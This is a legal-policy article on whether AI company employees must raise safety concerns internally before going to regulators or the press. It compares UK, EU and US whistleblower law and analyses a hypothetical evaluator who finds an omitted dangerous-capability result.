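# Should AI employees have to report concerns internally before going to regulators or the public?

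## What would an internal-first rule require of AI employees?

A whistleblower is someone who learns of wrongdoing or danger through work and reports it to a person or body able to act on it. Many countries bar employers from punishing whistleblowers, but the protection often depends on whom they told and in what order. An employee of an AI company who believes that one of its models is dangerous can tell the company, a public authority or the public. Under an internal-first rule, an employee who went to an authority or the public would be protected only if they had told the company first, subject to any exceptions.

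The argument for an internal-first rule is that the company built the model and can delay or fix it faster than anyone else. The argument against it is that the company may be the source of the problem and could suppress the report or punish the employee who made it. Laws in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States resolve this conflict differently, and some newer laws and bills deal specifically with AI companies.

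### The three channels

An internal report goes to the employer, through a manager, a compliance office, a hotline or the board. A letter to the board counts as internal even if it bypasses the chief executive. An external report goes to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or another public authority. A public disclosure gives the information to the press or the public, including through social media.

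*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) has the same three categories. Researchers sometimes define the categories differently. *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Expression in Working Life* (Lewis, Trygstad and Vandekerckhove, 2026) uses "external" for any report made outside the organisation and treats regulators as an intermediate step between the employer and the public. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) also counts leaks to newspapers as external, so its figures for external reports include more than reports to regulators.

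### Four possible rules

Ohio has an internal-first rule. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Reporting violations by state and local officials and employees* (2026), a person who learns at work of certain offences, including felonies and crimes likely to cause an imminent risk of physical harm, must tell a supervisor or other responsible officer orally and then file a written report. The employer has 24 hours to correct the violation or make a reasonable, good-faith effort to do so. If it does neither, the person may write to a prosecutor, a police officer or the relevant regulator. The person can go directly to the authorities about crimes under four chapters of the code, which deal with air pollution, waste and water.

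A similar rule for AI companies would also have to specify who inside the company must hear the concern, whether it has to be in writing, how long the employee must wait, what counts as an adequate response, and when the employee may skip internal reporting. A rule with a 24-hour wait is very different from one with a three-month wait.

Tiered protection sets stricter conditions the further the information travels from the employer. *Internal Whistleblowing in the US after Digital Realty Trust v Somers* (Andreadakis and Kafteranis, 2025) describes a traditional European version in which the whistleblower goes to the employer first, to the authorities if the internal system does not react or does not exist, and to the public as a last resort. Tiers this strict include an internal-first rule. A. J. Brown, an Australian scholar of whistleblowing, described a milder version to Canadian legislators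 in testimony published by openparliament.ca. It automatically protects internal reports of a reasonable suspicion, and also reports made directly to a regulator, even if the employer was not told first. A person who goes to a union, a civil society organisation or the media is protected only if the employer or regulator failed to deal adequately with an earlier report, or if there was no safe way to make one.

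Under a free choice of channel, employees can go to a regulator without first going to their employer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, protects employees who report to either a federal agency or their employer. A law that gives employees this choice can still set conditions on disclosures to the press.

The remaining option is to protect only external reports. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, has worked this way since 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled that its anti-retaliation remedy covers only people who reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US financial markets. An employee who told only a manager has no claim under the act.

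The table shows whom each rule would protect from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, harassment, loss of equity or other harm done to someone for reporting.

| Rule | Employee tells only the employer | Employee goes straight to an authority | Employee goes straight to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-first | Usually protected | Protected only under an exception | Protected only under an exception |
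| Tiered protection | Protected | Protected, on conditions that vary in strictness | Protected on the strictest conditions |
| Free choice of channel | Protected | Protected | Separate conditions, or no protection |
| External reports only | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |

### A condition for a remedy

Internal-first rules rarely forbid anyone to speak, but an employee who ignores one gives up the right to bring a claim for retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), produced by a group that California's governor convened, defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, employees usually enforce such protections through a lawsuit or an administrative complaint, seeking money or their job back. Ohio's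 statute shows how an employee typically loses that claim. It says that the person "shall" notify a supervisor and sets no penalty for failing to do so, but its ban on retaliation covers only reports that the section authorises, so an employee who skips this step is not protected.

Other parts of the law do restrict speech. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement can be sued for breach of contract, and one who discloses a trade secret can face a civil suit or even criminal charges. An employee therefore needs to find out both whether the disclosure is lawful and whether the company may retaliate for it. The order of reporting usually affects the second question.

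A remedy also arrives late, and often as a compromise. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports on retaliation complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). In fiscal year 2023, 891 complaints ended in the employee's favour, and 868 of these were settlements. In the other 23, OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated.

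An internal-first rule would restrict only people who would otherwise go outside first. It is hard to say how many there are. Beri and Baker found that the first report was internal in half of their 30 cases and external in the other half, while at least 83% of final reports were external. But they drew the cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, which probably favour people who went outside. Lewis and colleagues cite several studies in which people who reported externally had often reported to their employer first. The rule would require nothing new of those people, except perhaps proof of the internal report.

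### Two meanings of exhaustion

In whistleblowing law, "exhaustion" means using one procedure before turning to another, and the term has two uses. Exhaustion of internal channels means reporting a concern to the employer before telling an authority or the public. Administrative exhaustion applies only after the employer has retaliated, and means filing a retaliation complaint with a government agency before suing.

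OSHA receives retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal statutes. Some of these statutes have a "kick-out" provision, which, according to GAO, lets an employee take the case to federal court if the Secretary of Labor has not issued a final decision within a set period, typically 180 or 210 days. Dodd-Frank lets the employee sue without going through the Labor Department first.

A statute can require employees to report concerns internally first without also requiring them to go to an agency before suing over retaliation, and vice versa. Opposing one requirement is therefore no reason to oppose the other. Sarbanes-Oxley lets employees report to an agency without telling the company first, but those who suffer retaliation must file a complaint with OSHA before they can sue. A legislature could instead require internal reporting first and let employees who suffer retaliation go straight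 to court.

### Why the question arises for AI

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

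The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are. They wrote that companies then had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Governments have since narrowed the gap. California now requires the largest developers to publish a report with each model release, according to a summary of recent laws by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But each report is the company's own account of its tests, and someone who ran the tests or saw the raw results is much better placed to notice that something is missing.

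Outside safety testers are in the same position as employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that outsiders do a large share of safety testing, through access that the company can revoke. A rule written for employees doesn't settle whom these testers would have to tell first, or whether they have any protection.

Many of the harms that worry AI employees involve no violation of the law. In an example from the Institute for Law & AI, a company's tests show that its model, with a little manipulation, can give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a safety tester wants to tell the government. If the release violates no law or regulation, a statute that covers only reports of violations does not protect the tester. Alexis Ronickher and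 Isabel Rothberg, lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers, describe the same limit in general state laws in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

One way to close this gap would be to protect reports that a company has broken its own safety policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to this approach, which a draft report for California seemed to suggest, because a company could then reduce its exposure by adopting weaker policies. They preferred protecting employees who reasonably believe that there is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a test that some American whistleblower laws already use.

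Which concerns a law protects is a separate question from whether employees must raise them internally first. If a statute protects only reports of violations, an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law has no claim under it, even after telling the company first. Reporting such a danger externally is also less useful, because the authority may have no power to act, while the company can still change its plans.

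The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Such an agreement is in effect an internal-only rule written by the employer. OpenAI had tied one to departing employees' vested equity, which in Kokotajlo's case was worth nearly $2 million. Courts do not always enforce these agreements against whistleblowers, but specialists told GAO that even unenforceable ones deter employees, who may not know that a court would set them aside.

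Companies have legitimate secrets. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a competitor's trade secrets by hiring one of its employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Both objections apply more strongly to public disclosure than to a confidential report to an authority. The institute suggests that lawmakers could address the concern about trade secrets by protecting only reports to a designated government office.

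### What the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for

The signatories addressed their requests to companies rather than to legislatures. They asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. The company would not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, and would not retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
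3. It would support a culture of open criticism, in which employees could raise concerns with any of these bodies or with the public, so long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Under the third and fourth principles, employees would be free to raise a concern publicly at any time if they could do so without revealing trade secrets. If the concern involved confidential information, the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, and that public disclosure would be justified if the process failed. Until a company had such a process, employees should remain free to go to the public. In either case, they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

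This falls well short of an internal-first rule. The process employees would have to try first includes regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board, so nobody would have to tell the company before telling the authorities. It is closer to Brown's milder form of tiered protection, which places conditions only on the last step. The signatories left some hard details open, including who decides whether a process is adequate and how long an employee must wait before concluding that it has failed.

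### The evaluator case

A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. An evaluator at a company that develops advanced AI models tests them for dangerous capabilities. The evaluator believes the company's safety report on a new model leaves out a dangerous-capability result. The company plans to release the model in three weeks, and the evaluator has not yet raised the concern with anyone.

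## When does UK law protect a worker who goes outside the company?

Under UK law, the conditions for protection depend on whom the worker tells. Workers can go straight to a regulator on an official list without telling their employer. Those who go anywhere else, such as an unlisted public body or a newspaper, must meet further conditions, and reporting internally first is only one way to meet them. But the official list has no entry for AI safety, so workers at AI companies have less freedom than the law seems to offer.

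The rules are in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which was added by the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*. They apply in England, Scotland and Wales, and Northern Ireland has its own legislation. A worker who is dismissed or suffers other retaliation, which the Act calls "detriment", can bring a claim against the employer in an employment tribunal. "Worker" includes agency staff and some contractors. A safety tester employed by an outside organisation would usually have a claim only against that organisation, so the Act gives the tester little protection if the AI company cuts off access to its models.

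### Which concerns qualify

Whoever the recipient is, the disclosure must first qualify under section 43B. The worker must disclose information, and must reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show at least one of the following:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
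- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of information about any of these

The problem can be past, present or likely to occur.

For AI workers, the item about health and safety matters most because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a lawfully released model that helps with biological weapons, and a British safety tester could therefore qualify in that case. The tester would have to believe that someone's safety is likely to be endangered, which on an ordinary reading is easier to show than that someone is likely to be hurt.

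Section 43B applies wherever the failure occurs and whichever country's law governs it. An employee in London can therefore rely on an AI company's breach of a Californian reporting requirement.

A disclosure does not qualify for protection if the worker commits an offence by making it, for example by breaching the Official Secrets Act. This could affect employees who work with the government on classified tests.

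### The tiers

| Recipient | Conditions beyond section 43B | Must the employer hear first? |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (43C) | None | Not applicable |
| Prescribed person (43F) | Reasonable belief that the matter is within the recipient's remit and that the information is substantially true | No |
| Anyone else (43G) | Reasonable belief in substantial truth, no personal gain, one of three preconditions, and reasonableness | No, but an earlier internal report satisfies one precondition |
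| Anyone, about an exceptionally serious failure (43H) | Reasonable belief in substantial truth, no personal gain, exceptional seriousness, and reasonableness | No |

The employer tier is the easiest to satisfy because a worker needs only to make a qualifying disclosure to the employer, or to another person or company responsible for the problem. Under the Act, a report to someone outside the company also counts as a report to the employer if the worker follows a procedure the employer has authorised. An AI company could therefore name a government body in its whistleblowing policy and let staff report there under the lightest conditions.

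The law also protects workers who tell a lawyer about a concern while getting legal advice, with no further conditions. Section 43E protects disclosures to ministers, but only where ministers appoint the employer or some of its members under legislation, so it does not cover staff at an ordinary private company.

A prescribed person is a body or individual that the government has listed, by order, to receive reports on stated subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the subject falls within the listed remit, and is still protected if that belief is a reasonable mistake. The worker must also reasonably believe that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true, which is a stricter test than the Act applies to someone who tells a manager. The 1998 Act originally required good faith as well, but Parliament removed that condition in 2013 and added the public interest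 test.

### Going to anyone else

Section 43G covers disclosures to everyone else, including journalists, campaign groups and public bodies that are not on the list. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must meet at least one of three preconditions:

- **Fear of retaliation.** The worker reasonably believes that the employer will retaliate if the worker reports to the employer or to a prescribed person.
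- **Fear of concealment.** No prescribed person covers the failure, and the worker reasonably believes that someone is likely to conceal or destroy evidence if the employer hears of the concern.
- **An earlier report.** The worker has already disclosed substantially the same information to the employer or to a prescribed person.

Only the last of these conditions involves an earlier report, and that report can go to a prescribed person, such as a regulator, instead of the employer. Section 43G therefore doesn't require workers to report internally first. A worker can go to an outsider without telling the employer if they have good grounds to expect retaliation or have already told a prescribed person.

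Meeting a precondition is not enough, because the disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. The tribunal must have regard in particular to:

- who received the information
- how serious the failure is
- whether the failure is continuing or likely to occur in future
- whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else
- if the worker reported earlier, what the employer or prescribed person did about it, or might reasonably have been expected to do
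- if the worker reported earlier to the employer, whether the worker followed any procedure the employer had authorised

The European Court of Human Rights weighs similar factors in whistleblowing cases. Section 43G sets no waiting period after an internal report, unlike Ohio's statute, which has a 24-hour deadline. A worker could tell the company on Monday and a journalist on Tuesday and still meet the precondition, but would have to persuade a tribunal that one day was long enough to wait.

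Under section 43H, a worker need not fear retaliation or have told anyone before if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The conditions on truth, personal gain and reasonableness still apply, and the tribunal looks especially at who received the information. The government's guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* confirms that the legislation does not define "exceptionally serious", so tribunals and courts decide case by case. The failure must actually be exceptionally serious, and a worker who overestimates the danger can lose protection even if the belief was reasonable.

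The tiers also determine how far a confidentiality agreement binds a worker. Section 43J makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. An agreement like the one OpenAI gave departing employees could not stop a British worker from making a disclosure that meets the conditions of one of the tiers. If the disclosure falls outside the tiers, section 43J does not apply, and the worker may be sued for breach of contract and have no remedy for dismissal.

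### How tribunals have judged disclosures to the press

Workers who go to the press often lose their cases because tribunals find that doing so was unreasonable. The law firm Linklaters reports in *Blowing the whistle to the media* that the Employment Appeal Tribunal has said workers should not "go beyond the person who might immediately take action" without special circumstances.

Between 2009 and 2014, Edwin Jesudason, a children's surgeon at Alder Hey hospital in Liverpool, made allegations about the surgical department to the hospital trust, several regulators and the media, including Channel 4 and the BBC. Old Square Chambers' *Court of Appeal considers causation and the reach of s.43G* (2020) describes how Jesudason's legal claim failed. The Royal College of Surgeons had already investigated and thought the problems unlikely to recur, and some of the allegations were false. The Court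 of Appeal agreed that it was not reasonable to send mostly old or false complaints together to the media and other influential outsiders, even if one of them might have deserved disclosure on its own.

Jesudason had also sent one letter to many recipients, including the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator. The trust accepted that the Commission's copy met section 43F, and Jesudason argued that the other copies were therefore protected too. The court rejected this because it would have let workers avoid the conditions on wider disclosure by copying in a regulator. An AI worker who writes to a regulator and copies in a journalist would likewise have to justify the journalist's copy separately.

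Josie Stewart, a senior official at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, won a case over an anonymous interview she gave to the BBC's *Newsnight* about the government's handling of the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Protect, a charity that advises whistleblowers, writes in *Can civil servants ever blow the whistle to the press?* that Stewart was concerned that mismanagement was putting lives at risk and that senior people were giving misleading information. The department withdrew her security clearance and then dismissed her. In February 2025 an employment tribunal ruled that the withdrawal was unlawful and the dismissal unfair, as Markson (2025) reported in *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case*.

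The whistleblower won partly because the issue was already being argued in public. In a passage quoted in James and West's *FCDO whistleblower wins case against government*, the tribunal found it reasonable to go to the public service broadcaster when relevant information or allegations were already public and ministers were disputing them. That reasoning is less useful to someone who would be the first to reveal a problem. As an employment tribunal decision, it also does not bind later tribunals, unlike the Court of Appeal's ruling against Jesudason.

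### No prescribed person for frontier AI

The government's plain-language guide to the list, *Whistleblowing*, had no entry for AI safety when officials updated it on 26 November 2025. It also did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Even the "Cyber" heading listed only two energy authorities.

An amending order then took effect on 2 June 2026, adding some prescribed persons and changing the remits of others. One addition was the Security Industry Authority (2026), which regulates private security. The government's short note on the changes, in the update history of *Whistleblowing*, does not mention AI. A worker should still check the current schedule, because a new entry could change the legal position described here.

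The AI Security Institute's absence from the list fits how the government usually chooses prescribed persons. The government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance* explains that most of them have an authoritative or oversight relationship with their sector, often as regulators. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the law does not require prescribed persons to have regulatory power, and the list includes members of Parliament and the NSPCC, a children's charity.

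The institute is also the public body best placed to understand a report about a dangerous capability. In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (the institute's original name), the government gave it the job of evaluating advanced AI systems. The government argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge.

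Some existing entries in *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* might cover part of the subject:

- The Health and Safety Executive and local authorities can receive reports about dangers to the public arising from people's activities at work. For ordinary offices, the right recipient is usually the local council.
- The Secretary of State for Health and Social Care covers the protection of the public in England from disease and other dangers to health, which might include a model that helps people make biological weapons.
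- The Secretary of State for Business and Trade covers consumer safety and misconduct in relation to companies.
- Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers services regulated under the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner covers data protection.
- Any member of the House of Commons can receive a report, but only on a matter that appears elsewhere in the list.

A worker who reasonably believes that one of these entries covers their concern can report it under section 43F without telling the company. The health and safety entries have the broadest wording, but it is uncertain whether a tribunal would extend them to what strangers might do with a model after its release. A local council may also have nobody who can assess the report.

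### What the gap means under section 43G

If the AI Security Institute is not listed as a prescribed person, a report to it falls under section 43G unless the employer has authorised the report. The worker must then meet the same kinds of conditions as someone who goes to a newspaper. The institute's expertise and its ability to receive the information in confidence would help show that the report was reasonable, but the worker would still need to meet one of the preconditions.

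The gap makes the concealment precondition available, since it applies only when no prescribed person covers the failure. A worker with good reason to think that managers would delete test results could go directly to the institute. But the employer could argue that the failure was within the remit of the Health and Safety Executive or the local council. If the tribunal agreed, the worker could not rely on this precondition. A reasonable belief about the remit is enough under section 43F, but the concealment precondition depends on whether a prescribed person actually exists.

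The precondition based on fear of retaliation doesn't depend on the list, but the worker must reasonably believe that the employer *will* retaliate, and someone at a company with a good record may have little to support that belief. An earlier report is much easier to prove, because a dated email to a manager is enough. Telling the company first is therefore often the safest course for a worker who wants to approach the institute, even though the Act has no general rule requiring it.

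Adding the institute to the list would change this. The listing would have to cover dangers that don't involve breaking the law, or it would leave out many of AI workers' concerns. Workers could then report to the institute without meeting any of the section 43G preconditions. But workers who wanted to go to the press could no longer rely on fear of concealment for matters within the institute's remit.

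### Reform

The government could make that change quickly, because a minister can add a prescribed person by order without a new Act. UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package* (2026) records that a minister signed the latest order on 28 April and that it came into force five weeks later.

Wider reform has moved more slowly. The Department for Business and Trade commissioned the accountancy firm Grant Thornton to evaluate the whistleblowing framework, and the firm gathered evidence in late 2023. Its report, *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), draws on 67 publications, 35 interviews and six focus groups. Some whistleblowers and publications identified technology as one of the sectors with no specific prescribed person. Whistleblowers also had trouble working out which body to contact,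 and some were surprised that prescribed persons generally could not protect them from retaliation.

The evaluation is better evidence of where people run into difficulty than of how often they do. Grant Thornton reached no overall conclusion about whether the law works, and cautioned that most of the views it collected were negative. People whose employers quietly fixed a problem are hard to find. The firm also tried to extract information from tribunal judgments with a generative AI model, but the results were too inaccurate to analyse.

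One suggestion in the accompanying *Appendices A to K* is a central body for whistleblowing. Campaigners have long proposed an Office of the Whistleblower, and Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill in 2022 to create one, but it did not become law. Such an office could save AI workers from having to work out where to report, provided that reports to it were protected in the same way as reports to a prescribed person. It would still need expert help to judge an AI safety test. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed an independent AI regulator built on the AI Security Institute, which would address the lack of expertise more directly.

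From April 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 adds sexual harassment to the concerns that qualify for protection, but it does not change the rules on the order of reporting. The suggestions in Grant Thornton's evaluation are not formal recommendations, and the firm did not assess their cost or feasibility.

### The evaluator case under UK law

If the evaluator works in Britain, the concern about the missing test result probably qualifies. The result may tend to show that the release would endanger people, and deliberately omitting it may count as concealing that danger. If the omission also breaches a reporting law in California or elsewhere, the evaluator can rely on that as well. A vague statement that the model is unsafe would be much weaker than one that identifies the test, the result and what is missing from the report.

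The evaluator is protected against retaliation for telling a manager or the board immediately, or for taking legal advice first. Going directly to the AI Security Institute is riskier. Unless the company has authorised such reports, the evaluator would probably not meet the preconditions for protection, because nothing in the facts so far suggests that the company would retaliate or destroy evidence. The answer would be different if a manager had ordered staff to delete the test logs or had dismissed a colleague for raising a similar concern.

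An internal report would remove that obstacle as soon as the evaluator sent it. If the company then refused to correct the safety report, or had not responded as the release approached, a confidential report to the institute would have a good chance of being reasonable, because the danger would be serious and still to come, and the institute would have the expertise to assess it. The time the evaluator should allow for a response would depend on how quickly the company could check the result.

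The evaluator could avoid telling the company by reporting to the local council, the health secretary or an MP under section 43F, if they reasonably believed that the concern fell within a listed remit. That report would then count as the earlier report required before going to the institute. This route is legally less certain, and the evaluator might spend much of the remaining three weeks finding someone who understood the problem.

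Going to a newspaper would be harder to justify while the company or the institute could still act, particularly if the article revealed how to reproduce the capability. The evaluator would have a stronger case if the company released the model and publicly denied a danger that others had already raised, as ministers did in Stewart's case. Section 43H might protect an immediate disclosure if the omitted result showed that the model could help someone kill large numbers of people. But the evaluator would have to act without knowing whether a tribunal would find the failure exceptionally serious and the choice of recipient reasonable.

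## When does EU law protect a worker who goes to a regulator or to the public?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects workers whether they report to their employer first or go straight to a public authority. Unless an exception applies, it protects workers who go public only if they have first told an authority and given it time to act, which can mean waiting three months or longer. Since 2 August 2026 the same rules have applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

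A directive sets minimum standards that each member state has to write into its own law. Workers therefore sue under French, Irish or German law, which may be more generous than the directive but should not be less. In a guide for whistleblowers at AI companies, Koivula and Koch write that every member state had passed a law by July 2025, but that a 2024 European Commission report found weaknesses in several of these laws, including in the protection against retaliation.

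### Who can report, and about what

The directive covers reports of a "breach", meaning conduct that violates EU law in one of the listed areas or defeats the purpose of those rules. The areas include product safety, public health, consumer protection and network security. Unlike British law, the directive has no category for dangers to health or safety that break no law. It does cover breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

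The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope. Workers who make an honest mistake are still protected. A worker's motives for reporting are irrelevant.

The directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, the staff of subcontractors and suppliers, job applicants, former workers and shareholders. It also protects organisations that these people own or work for, and it forbids ending a contract for services early as retaliation. This gives outside safety testers more protection than they have in the UK. If an AI company cancels a testing organisation's contract because one of the testers reported a breach, both the tester and the organisation can rely on the directive.

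The directive also makes retaliation claims easier to win. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had other good reasons. Confidentiality agreements cannot take these rights away. A worker is not liable for revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to expose the breach. But a worker who commits a separate crime to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account, can still be prosecuted.

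### Reporting to an authority

Article 7 requires member states to encourage workers to report internally first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. A worker who goes directly to an authority loses no protection, because Article 10 allows workers to report there with or without reporting internally first.

Under the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, people who report to the authorities should have protection "in all cases". The same passage describes situations in which internal channels are unlikely to work, such as when the person ultimately responsible is involved in the breach, someone might destroy evidence or the danger is urgent. An employer might argue that reporting directly to the authorities is meant only for those situations, but the protection is not limited to them.

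Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal channel, keep the reporter's identity confidential and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up. They must also tell their workers how to report to the authorities, so an AI company that advertises only its own hotline does not comply.

Choosing the wrong authority is less of a problem than it can be in the UK, because an authority without power over the matter must pass the report to one that has it and tell the worker it has done so.

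### Going public after a report

Article 15 protects public disclosure in two situations. The first, in Article 15(1)(a), has three conditions:

1. The worker reported "internally and externally, or directly externally".
2. The time allowed for a response has run out.
3. Nobody took appropriate action within that time.

A worker who tells only a manager and hears nothing for a year has therefore not met the first condition, because no authority has received the report. Koivula and Koch describe the rule more loosely, as requiring an earlier internal *or* external report, and a worker who relied on that description could lose protection. The recitals support the stricter reading, since they refer to a breach that remains unaddressed "despite internal and external reporting". UK law is easier to satisfy because an internal report alone meets one of the preconditions in section 43G, although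 the disclosure must still be reasonable.

Member states can soften this condition, because the directive lets them give workers more protection. It also allows separate national rules that protect people who give information directly to the press.

The third condition depends on whether appropriate action was taken, and a reply alone does not settle that. The directive defines feedback as information about the steps that the recipient has taken or plans to take, and the reasons for them. An authority could reply on time and still fail to take appropriate action. Closing the case can also be appropriate, if the authority reasonably concludes that the breach was clearly minor. The recitals call for an objective assessment, so a worker who merely disagrees with the outcome would be taking a risk by going to a newspaper.

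### How long the wait can last

An employer has seven days to acknowledge an internal report and then up to three months to give feedback. If it sends no acknowledgement, the three months start when the seven days end. The longest wait is therefore three months and seven days.

An authority also has seven days to acknowledge a report. It must give feedback within three months, or six in duly justified cases, but Article 11 does not specify when this period starts. The table assumes that it starts when the authority acknowledges the report on the seventh day. If it starts when the authority receives the report, the waits in the second and third rows are seven days shorter.

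| What the worker does | Longest wait before going public, if the authority has three months | Longest wait, if the authority has six months |
|---|---|---|
| Tells only the employer | Waiting does not open this route | Waiting does not open this route |
| Tells the authority directly, or tells both on the same day | 3 months and 7 days | 6 months and 7 days |
| Tells the employer, waits for its deadline to pass, then tells the authority | 6 months and 14 days | 9 months and 14 days |

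The directive does not require the long wait in the last row. A worker who has told the employer can go to an authority the next day. Reporting to both at once gives the company the same opportunity to fix the problem and can save the worker more than three months.

These figures are maximums. The directive calls for feedback within a "reasonable timeframe" of no more than three months, so a worker with an urgent concern could argue that the reasonable time was shorter. Someone who has reported to both the employer and an authority faces a similar uncertainty, because Article 15 refers to the employer's deadline "or" the authority's. The worker might argue that it is enough for the employer's to pass, but it would be safer to wait for the authority.

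### Going public without waiting

The second situation, in Article 15(1)(b), requires no earlier report to anyone. The worker must have reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because there is an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- Reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation.
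- An authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively because of the particular circumstances, for example because someone may conceal or destroy evidence, or because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer or is itself involved.

The exception for danger gives more protection than the UK's rule on exceptionally serious failures to a worker who misjudges the risk, because the worker only needs a reasonable belief that the danger exists. The recitals list physical harm to a person as one kind of irreversible damage.

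The retaliation exception concerns the risk from reporting to an authority. A worker may be sure that a manager would dismiss anyone who complained internally, but that fear may not justify going to the press if the authority can keep the worker's name from the company. The worker would have a better argument if only two people knew about the problem and the company could easily guess who had reported it.

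The last exception could also cover an authority that lacks the power or expertise to act, since destruction of evidence and collusion are only examples. But the worker would have to point to something about the particular case, because the waiting periods would have little purpose if a general complaint that regulators are slow were enough.

### How the internal-first rule disappeared

The EU came close to adopting an internal-first rule. The Commission's April 2018 proposal would generally have protected workers who reported to an authority only if they had first reported internally and the company had failed to take appropriate action within a reasonable time of up to three months. The proposal made exceptions for some workers, including those who had no internal channel, could not reasonably be expected to use one, or believed that using one could undermine an investigation.

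The Commission argued that reporting internally first would get information quickly to the people who could fix the problem and would spare companies unjustified damage to their reputation. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep the rule. France was among the rule's supporters, and a 2016 French law already required whistleblowers to go to their employer first.

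The Parliament wanted workers to be free to choose whether to report internally first. Its lead negotiator, the French MEP Virginie Rozière, and campaign groups for whistleblowers and journalists argued that requiring an internal report first would warn the wrongdoer and expose the worker to retaliation before any authority knew about the problem. They also objected to the exceptions, because a worker would have had to decide before reporting whether one applied, and a court could later disagree.

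In March 2019, negotiators reached a compromise that removed the requirement to report internally before going to authorities but kept conditions on public disclosure. The European Parliament (2019) adopted its position on 16 April. The recitals still use the Commission's argument as a reason to encourage internal reporting, and they cite studies showing that most whistleblowers report internally anyway. If that is true, companies lost fewer early warnings under the compromise than its opponents feared, though the studies' finding does not show how many of the remaining cases a company would have fixed.

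The time limit in the 2018 proposal would have been a serious problem at AI companies. Unless an exception applied, an employee who discovered a danger three weeks before a release might have had to wait until more than two months after the release to approach a regulator.

### The European Convention on Human Rights

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects workers in Europe. It guarantees freedom of expression, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it to whistleblowers. The Convention binds the UK and every EU member state. A worker can rely on it in a national court, and can complain to the Strasbourg court against the state if the national courts fail to protect them.

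The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, the head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters that suggested political pressure on prosecutors, and the office dismissed him. According to a later judgment of the Court, the Moldovan courts sided with the employer, partly because Guja had not consulted other heads of department first. The Court unanimously disagreed. It said that employees should generally go first to a superior or another competent authority, and to the public only as a last resort. But Guja's office had no procedure for such reports, and the Prosecutor General had known about the pressure for months with no sign of responding.

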